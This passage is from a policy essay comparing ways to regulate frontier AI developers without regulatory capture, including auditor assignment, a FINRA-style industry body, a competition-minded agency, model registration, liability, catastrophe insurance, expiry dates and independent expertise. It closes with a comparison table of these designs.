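Anthropic's leaked draft bill would also have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, which is one of Ramzanali and Lenhart's objections to it. Past employment can create a conflict of interest too, because the people who know how to test frontier models often learned to do so inside the companies. Beth Barnes founded METR, a nonprofit evaluator that grew out of a research centre started by Paul Christiano. Both had worked on AI alignment and evaluation at OpenAI, and Christiano later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

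Evaluators' past jobs at AI companies aren't evidence of bias. Someone who has built frontier models is probably better at testing them, and former employees can be a company's harshest critics. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a more obvious reason to soften its criticism. If evaluators had to publish their fees, shareholdings, past employment and terms of access, outsiders could judge whether each one is likely to be biased.

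A state could also prevent developers from punishing strict auditors. New York and Illinois will collect yearly fees from large developers anyway, so either state could add the cost of an audit to the fee and randomly assign each developer a licensed auditor. A developer that disliked its auditor's findings could not then switch to another auditor, and officials could not pick a friendly one for a favoured company.

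### An industry body on the FINRA model

Several AI leaders favour a self-regulatory body like FINRA, whose members are the stockbrokers it oversees. FINRA writes rules for them, such as a duty to supervise their staff, and can fine members, suspend them or expel them, which shuts them out of the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve FINRA's rules and also enforces the securities laws itself.

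An industry body would have plenty of expertise and could update its standards faster than Congress. But Hadfield points out that FINRA has a monopoly, whereas Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would compete. A start-up that thought an AI version of FINRA was treating it unfairly would have no other body to join. The government would also find it hard to threaten to close the body, because nobody else could immediately take over its work.

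Hadfield's history of registration includes medieval guilds, a much older form of self-regulation. Rulers gave guilds the exclusive right to practise a trade, and the guilds used their membership lists to control who could enter it. An AI body would have similar power if developers had to join it and existing members set the conditions. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so their interests vary widely. But an AI body might start with the six companies that signed the September accord, each of which would gain if a new rival failed to qualify.

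FINRA's disciplinary record is also disputed. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds "little evidence" that FINRA adequately polices brokers, even with the SEC behind it. This is a critic's judgement, and it isn't evidence of how brokers would have behaved without FINRA. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, is less dismissive but thinks self-regulation can be only a small part of a larger system. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who quote both, add that federal courts have tied FINRA's legitimacy to the SEC's supervision.

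AI has no equivalent of the SEC to approve such a body's rules or overturn an unfair expulsion, so Congress would need to create one first. Meta might oppose even that, because Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

### A public agency that must promote competition

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect people's data. They combine these tasks because a few large technology companies control most of the cloud computing, search engines, web browsers and app stores that AI companies depend on. A law that covers only frontier models leaves that control in place. For example, a start-up with an excellent safety record could still fail because the company that rents it chips also sells a competing model.

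An agency with a duty to promote competition would have to consider who could not afford to comply with a safety rule before adopting it. It might also require large companies to give rivals fair access to their services, as British regulators did with BT's telephone lines.

The Civil Aeronautics Board had expert staff and broad powers over competition, and it used those powers to keep new trunk airlines out for forty years. The powers that Congress grants an agency therefore matter more than its stated purpose. Requiring an incumbent to share a facility helps entrants, while a power to refuse newcomers permission gives incumbents a reason to lobby for refusals. A duty to promote competition could also conflict with safety, because officials who wanted to keep a struggling developer in business might excuse it from an expensive test.

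Even the people proposing a new agency have not settled how to design one that resists capture. Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026), in *New Digital Regulator Summit 2026*, list this as a subject for research. They also ask whether a commission would work better than a single director, and how an agency could keep its protections when a new administration takes over. A commission would be slower, but lobbyists would have to win over several people. Vague powers have also become riskier, because after recent Supreme Court decisions courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A developer with good lawyers would therefore have a better chance of defeating a rule that Congress had not plainly authorised.

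Ball doubts that Congress would pay for such an agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips, lacked money and worked with outdated computer systems despite often having support from both parties. A poorly funded agency has to rely on the companies for information, which is a common route to capture. Congress is also unlikely to pass anything this ambitious soon. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to push for frontier safety rules, but warns that divided government makes the result uncertain.

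Hadfield proposes a smaller first step, a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would confidentially tell the government each model's size, training data, testing methods and known risks, but would not have to meet any safety standard. Business customers would have to check that a model was on the register, which would put pressure on foreign developers to comply too.

Registration should cost an entrant little, and officials would learn about the technology from the filings. They could also stop the use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. That power could save lives, but it would make registration close to a licence. Without published grounds for suspension and a quick appeal, officials would have the kind of discretion that allowed the Commerce Department to shut down Anthropic's models in June.

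### Lawsuits and insurance

Relying on lawsuits leaves less room for capture than relying on an agency, because a company can spend years getting to know a regulator but can't know in advance which jury will hear its case. It also lets an entrant release a model without waiting for approval. Companies can still lobby legislators for protection from lawsuits, which Ball's certification scheme would grant them.

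Ball has several objections to relying on liability. Victims tend to sue the richest company involved, which may not be the one most at fault. Only about half of the money from American injury lawsuits reaches the victims, and most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would set the first safety standards as they decided individual accident cases. He also thinks open-weight developers would almost always be liable, because a court could compare them with closed developers, which can do more to prevent misuse. As the earlier examples showed, victims also can't recover more than the company owns.

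Compulsory insurance would deal with that last problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers also make their customers safer. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. Insurance can make customers careless because someone else will pay for an accident, but an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has good reason to inspect its customers. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on what it finds.

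Competition between insurers can weaken this effect. If one insurer pays to develop a better safety method, its competitors can copy the method and charge less. Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance only for a few major developers and only against catastrophes. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would provide the cover.

A narrow requirement would spare start-ups the $10 million premium in the earlier example. But when an entrant grew large enough to need insurance, its competitors would own the only company that could sell it insurance. They could charge too much or insist that the newcomer adopt their safety methods. Legislators could make the insurer accept every applicant on published terms, but then it could not turn away a developer it considered dangerous.

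It is also unclear whether insurers could price the worst risks. Trout finds that they do fairly well with dangers they have already thought about, such as nuclear accidents. The September 11 attacks and the long business closures during Covid-19 surprised them, though governments did not foresee those either.

### Published criteria, deadlines and expiry dates

In almost any of these designs, officials can publish the criteria for approving a model as a safeguard, so that a start-up can test its model before it applies. Hadfield and Clark describe an unusually exact example, a Chinese technical standard for generative AI. A developer must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. In sample tests, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

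A developer in China can find out whether its model reaches 95 percent without having connections in government. But exact criteria can still serve a bad purpose, and China's rules also require these services to uphold "core socialist values". A developer may also train its model to pass a familiar kind of test without making it much safer. For tests of hacking ability, a government could publish the pass mark and the procedure but keep the questions secret.

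A deadline helps only if something happens when officials miss it. If the developer may release its model once the deadline passes, officials can't hold up a start-up indefinitely, but an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through. A compromise would make officials explain the delay to a judge and ask for more time. This would take the government some effort, and would most help small companies that couldn't afford to sue.

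A company that profits from a bad rule normally only has to block its repeal, but if the rule has an expiry date, the company has to persuade legislators to renew it. This partly addresses the problem Coate and Morris described, in which companies adapt to a policy and then fight harder to keep it.

Expiry dates don't necessarily reduce lobbying. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million a year to each of two rivals. If it lasts ten years, the prize is $1 billion, and in Tullock's lottery they spend $500 million between them. If it lasts three years, the prize is $300 million and they spend $150 million, but they have to fight again at every renewal, so over ten years they still spend about $500 million. Renewals give legislators several chances to correct a mistake, but also several chances to collect campaign money by threatening not to renew.

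Expiry dates can also end good rules. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, for example, is due to expire, and the federal draft would renew it. If a safety duty expired automatically, large developers could get rid of it by blocking a vote to renew it, which is much easier in the Senate than passing a repeal. Expiry dates therefore make most sense for the parts of a law that benefit the industry, such as the draft's override of state AI laws. Under the present text, the override would end after three years, and the states could then act again if the federal rules turned out to be weak. For safety duties, a required review like California's yearly recommendations carries less risk.

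### Expertise that companies don't pay for

Most of these designs need officials who can tell when a company is misleading them. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, with funding that doesn't come from AI companies. They also want stricter ethics and transparency rules and better access to policymakers for groups outside the industry.

AI companies currently provide much of the teaching policymakers receive about AI. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes programmes for policymakers that include dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Such visits can be useful, but the hosts decide what their guests see. Training should aim to give officials enough knowledge to recognise which answers to distrust.

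The cost is small compared with the size of the industry. The federal draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, about 17 times Anthropic and OpenAI's combined lobbying spending in 2025 as reported by Transformer. Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Private foundations could pay for experts outside government, but a foundation that worries mainly about catastrophes may hire people who agree with it, so several funders with different concerns would be safer than one.

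### Comparing the designs

Legislators can combine many of these designs. The table gives a rough judgement of what each would do by itself.

| Design | Cost to an entrant | Discretion left to officials | Ability to prevent serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion research-spending threshold | None below the threshold | Low | Depends on the duties attached; misses dangerous models from cheaper developers |
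| Competing licensed regulators | Moderate, with a choice of methods | Moderate | Potentially high, but weak if each regulator has only a few clients |
| Voluntary certification with legal protection | Low, unless customers insist on it | Low | Moderate; developers have less reason to fear lawsuits |
| Audits by auditors that developers choose | None below the Illinois thresholds | Low | Low to moderate |
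| Audits by randomly assigned, licensed auditors | None if limited to large developers | Moderate | Moderate to high if developers must act on the findings |
| Industry body like FINRA | Potentially high | Low, but members gain power over rivals | Low without a public agency above it |
| Expert agency with a competition duty | Low to moderate | High | High if it has money and independence |
| Register of advanced models | Low | High if officials can suspend a registration | Low without suspension, moderate with it |
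| Liability alone | Low | Very low | Low for damage larger than a company can pay for |
| Catastrophe insurance for major developers | None at first, possibly high once it grows | Low | Moderate for risks that insurers understand |
| Published criteria and enforceable deadlines | Reduces the cost of other rules | Reduces it | Depends on the quality of the tests |
| Expiry dates | No direct cost | Little change; legislators decide on renewal | Can remove bad rules, but also good ones |
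| Independently funded expertise | None | No change | Indirect; makes the other designs work better |
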